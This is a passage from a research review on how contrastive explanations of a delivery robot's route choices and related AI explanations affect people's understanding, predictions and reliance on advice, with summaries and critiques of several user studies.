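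score = 1 − (cost of predicted route − cost of best route) / (cost of worst route − cost of best route)

On the map with five routes, a prediction would score 1 for A, 0.93 for E, 0.43 for B and 0 for C, the robot's worst route.

Participants should also describe the weights, but only after making their predictions, so that questions about the weights don't influence the predictions. Sanneman and Shah suggest having people pick the robot's objectives from a list that includes false ones and give each a relative weight. The score measures how much their answers overlap with the truth, including which of each pair of objectives has the larger weight. But which weight is larger depends on the units. For this robot, an intrusion point outweighs a second but not a minute. A better question would be "How many extra seconds would this robot spend to avoid one intrusion point?" After the training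 above, any answer from 18 to 45 is reasonable for the first three groups that can infer it, and people who saw the weights should answer 20.

The test would need more people than the 2020 study because adding the robot's reasons to the alternatives probably has a smaller effect than showing the alternatives at all. Judging by the precision of the 2020 results, roughly 240 people per group, each giving three answers, would provide an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in the odds. If each person made six predictions, the test would need fewer people.

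The same participants could then do the 2020 task with new maps and a cost profile. If full explanations improved their judgments of plans but not their predictions, they would probably be using the explanations to evaluate the alternatives and learning little about the robot. If people predicted just as well without the robot's reasons, designers could leave out the last sentence of the template and use the time to show another route.

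## What other user studies add

Nobody appears to have run the test proposed above, but researchers have tried related explanations on people in other tasks. Some only asked people how well they understood. Others checked whether people could describe a system, predict its actions, find better plans or make better decisions on their own.

### Ratings of robot explanations

Two months after the 2020 navigation study appeared, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, presented a way to explain single turns along a robot's route. To keep explanations short, their robot comments only on *critical states*, where the choice of action makes a large difference. For each action *a* in state *s*, the planner calculates the expected amount still to come, here the remaining distance:

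ω(s, a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)

A state is critical if the gap between its highest and lowest ω exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. In one example, a robot on a grid can move east, which leaves about 5.7 squares to travel, or south, which leaves about 9.7. The gap is 4 squares and the threshold is zero, so the robot explains this turn. It says: "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." It can also give flexibility as a reason, because moving east leaves it four options at later critical squares, while moving south leaves it only two.

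Chen and colleagues recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them three maps, each with a route and seven versions of the explanation. One version gave no explanation, and the fullest gave one or both reasons for each critical turn. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how far they trusted it to be correct. They rated their understanding higher when the robot gave a reason for a turn than when it only named the turn. But they gave lower ratings when it described only the critical turns than when it listed every turn, and 57.7% preferred the full list, while 26.3% preferred the shorter one. The researchers had predicted that the fullest version would raise understanding. It did not, though people spent less time on it than on the list of every turn.

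These ratings are weak evidence about tradeoffs, because every route in the study minimised only distance. A robot with three objectives could only replace "the shortest route" with "the lowest total cost", which would not tell anyone what it gave up. The statistical tests also treated 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them. It is also unclear whether participants read an explicit contrast, because the conference paper's example of the fullest version includes the words "instead of other directions", but the example in Chen and colleagues' preprint, which reports the same results, does not.

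Critical states also leave out some of the most informative choices. At a junction where the robot can only continue along A or switch to E, the gap in total cost is $5. A threshold of $10 would exclude this junction, even though rejecting E reveals more about the robot's weights than rejecting B.

Nilsson's 2023 route tool had a similar feature, a list of the places where the best routes for different objectives separate or meet. Seven people rated how much each of the tool's features helped with the arithmetic, the time pressure and the complexity of the maps. For the arithmetic, they favoured the written features and the display of several routes at once. The list of places was not among their favourites, and one person found it annoying to look up each place on the map. The tool's written explanation could compare the chosen route only with the best route for the most heavily weighted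 objective, so Nilsson suggests letting users pick which two routes to compare.

### Comparing actions instead of whole plans

*Reward decomposition* also explains single actions, but it shows what each objective contributes. In reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in state *s*, counting all the reward it expects afterwards. If the designer divides the reward into types, the agent can learn a separate value for each type *c*, and these add up to the total:

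Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a)

Researchers first used such divisions to speed up learning. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used them in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to compare two actions by their tradeoffs among the types. They also introduced *minimum sufficient explanations*, which name the fewest types that account for the preference. Such an explanation comparing A with B would need to name both collisions and intrusion.

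A program can draw the values as bars, one for each type. For the delivery robot, the bars would be in dollars, so a user could see how much each objective counted, which the five-slot sentence leaves out. But she could not separate the amount from the weight, because a $40 bar for collisions might mean 0.20 collisions at $200 each or 0.40 at $100.

Comparing actions also changes the alternative. Suppose A starts with a left turn out of the lobby, while B and E both start with a right turn. The value of turning right is calculated as if the robot then takes the best route available, which is E. The bars for the right turn would therefore be $275, $50 and $80, and a user who asked about B would see no figures for it. The bars that distinguish B from E belong to a later junction, which a robot on route A never reaches. Comparing actions suits a user who wonders about one turn, and it needs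 no extra planning if the robot already has the values. A user who asks about a particular route that differs from A in several decisions needs a comparison of whole plans.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the bars with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. The agent divided its reward into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw the bars, and another saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing the choice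 and any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars alone did not significantly improve on no explanation, although the two groups with bars, pooled together, did better than the two without them (p = 0.012). The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent, which expected penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars.

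No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At two decision points where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than chance. At three others, people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, describes the mental effort that the combined explanation required as disproportionately high.

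People who can say what an agent values may therefore still be unable to predict what it will do, which is a reason to measure both abilities in any test of the robot's explanations. But the comparison may understate how much people can learn from the bars. Even the group without explanations saw the score change after each attack, so it could learn some of the rewards by watching. A planner's values would also not contain the errors that this agent learned in training.

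### Finding better plans with the help of conflicts

An answer about conflicts lists what every plan with a requested property must give up. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) tested whether such answers help people find better plans. Crowdworkers planned deliveries by trucks with limited fuel, a family's afternoon of errands and sports, and a day's work for a Mars rover. Each task had 13 or 14 goals, and no plan could achieve them all. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus of up to £2.50 for plans with more points.

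Participants chose some goals, and the program either produced a plan or reported that none existed. They could then change their choice and try again for up to 30 minutes. One group could also ask why a plan missed a goal. The answer listed sets of goals, and achieving the missing goal would mean giving up at least one goal from each set. The program ignored the points when it produced plans and answers, so participants had to work out for themselves which goals were worth giving up.

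Eifler analysed 50 people per group in each task, except in the family task, where the group with explanations had 70. The group with explanations had a higher average score in all three tasks. The difference was significant throughout the family task and from the fifteenth minute of the truck task. It was not significant at any point checked in the rover task, where the groups ended almost level (p = 0.88). Eifler attributes the rover result partly to inexperience with the tool, since the rover task had 102 minimal conflicts, against 25 in the family task and 37 in the truck task. Even among people who had used the tool before, the difference in the rover task was not significant.

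Eifler's exclusions make the gains less certain. She excluded people who did not complete the study in a meaningful way, but in the group with explanations she also excluded anyone who asked no questions. She removed 31 of the 139 people recruited for that group and 5 of the 92 in the other. Those who never asked may have been the least motivated, and the group without explanations had no such filter. The exclusions were also heaviest among newcomers to the truck and family tasks, where explanations seemed to help. An analysis that kept everyone in their original group would show whether offering explanations raises scores, even if some people don't use them.

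The scores are still better evidence than ratings, because participants had to use the information to make tradeoffs. They rated the answers about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they were not clearly more confident than the other group that they knew which goals could be achieved together, and they found the tasks about as difficult. They could also consult the answers throughout, so the scores don't measure what they would remember.

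People who got no explanations suggested ones they would have liked. About 16% of the suggestions were about conflicts between goals, and 14% about the rules of the task, such as whether a child's guitar could stay at the music lesson. Lists of conflicts don't answer questions about the rules. Fouilhé and colleagues have since used a similar family-afternoon task to compare ways of presenting the answers.

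### Anticipating what a person would choose

None of these researchers tested which alternative is best to show. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, using a task in which people choose one of seven exercises for a fictional person. The right answer depends on the person's fitness, goals and preferences, which a program combines in a weighted sum. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise expert's choices and another from ordinary people's choices.

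The second set lets the program predict which exercise most people would pick. In one example, a 62-year-old woman wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The program recommends pilates, with the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. Like the robot's template, the explanation leaves out the aspects on which the two options are equal.

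The researchers analysed data from 628 people, whom they had randomly assigned to five groups. Each person answered five questions alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone.

*Share of correct answers on the last five questions, adjusted for performance on the first five.*

| Help on the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with reasons for it only | 39% |
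| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own first choice | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the comparison with the predicted choice than from reasons for the recommendation alone, but the gain was less than half a question out of five. The comparison's advantage over one with a random alternative was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and it did not differ significantly from a comparison with the person's own choice. Predicting a person's choice may therefore work about as well as asking for it, and people liked it better. Those who had to choose first felt less competent and less free in their decisions.

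A robot could choose its alternative the same way, by planning once with its own weights and once with a typical user's, then comparing the two routes. If typical users value an intrusion point at $10, the second route is E, the compromise that a search with a large minimum improvement misses. But a user who values a point at $50 would also hear about E, although she needs to hear about D. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that people's choices of exercise varied widely, and suggested predicting each person's choice separately.

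The study also comes closest of these to testing whether comparisons teach people weights, because participants faced new cases without help. It doesn't settle the question, because they may have learned facts about exercise, such as that pilates improves flexibility, rather than how much the expert valued each aspect. How much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt, which is another reason not to rely on ratings like those Chen and colleagues collected.

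### Accepting wrong recommendations

Buçinca and colleagues made the program's recommendation wrong in about 29% of cases. People followed the wrong advice 58% of the time when the program compared it with the predicted choice, and just as often when it gave only reasons in favour. The rates for the other two comparisons were 54% and 59%, also not significantly different. When the advice was wrong, people who received it chose the right exercise 14% of the time, while people who answered the same questions without help did so 29% of the time.

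In the navigation study, by contrast, explanations seem to have cut acceptance of unsuitable plans from about 56% to 25%. The alternatives probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. When the exercise program was wrong, it compared its recommendation with an even worse exercise, so neither option was right. In the navigation study, one of the robot's alternatives could suit the user better than its own plan. Unlike people in the exercise task, participants could evaluate each route to find out.

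Research on other kinds of advice gives little reason to expect that explanations alone protect people from bad advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) covers 3,544 decisions in which an AI system disagreed with a person's first choice. People switched to the system's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but these rates do not show how much the explanations contributed.

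*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares advice given with and without ordinary-language explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn that the overall improvement isn't evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their average results.

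The content of an explanation may matter more than whether people get one. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model gave evidence for and against each claim it checked, which reduced people's reliance on its wrong answers. The equivalent for a robot would be to show a route that might suit the user better than its own, with the values she needs to check whether it does, whereas the words "not worth" present only the case for the robot's route.

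*User studies of related explanations.*

| Study | Task | Comparison shown | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Read explanations of a robot's turns | The chosen turn with other directions | Self-rated understanding and trust; preference; time | Reasons raised rated understanding; limiting the explanation to critical turns lowered it |
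| Nilsson, 2023 | Find and explain the best route | The best route for the user's weights with the best for each objective | Spoken explanations; rated helpfulness | Explanations improved with use, but there was no control group |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2019 | Watch an agent play a game | Expected rewards of different actions, by type | Descriptions of the agent; predictions of its actions | Bars with saliency maps improved descriptions; predictions did not improve over time |
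| Eifler, 2025 | Choose among conflicting goals | A missing goal with the goals it would rule out | Points reached; rated helpfulness | Higher scores in two of three tasks, after uneven exclusions |
| Buçinca and colleagues, 2024 | Choose an exercise for someone | The recommendation with a predicted, random or personal choice | Later decisions without help; acceptance of wrong advice | The predicted choice taught more than one-sided reasons; acceptance of wrong advice was similar |
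| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025 | Decide whether to switch to an AI system's answer | The person's first choice with the system's | Switches to right and wrong answers | 48% switched when the system was right, 34% when it was wrong |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026 | Decide with AI advice | None; advice with or without explanations | Acceptance of correct advice; rejection of wrong advice | More acceptance of correct advice; no clear change in rejection of wrong advice |
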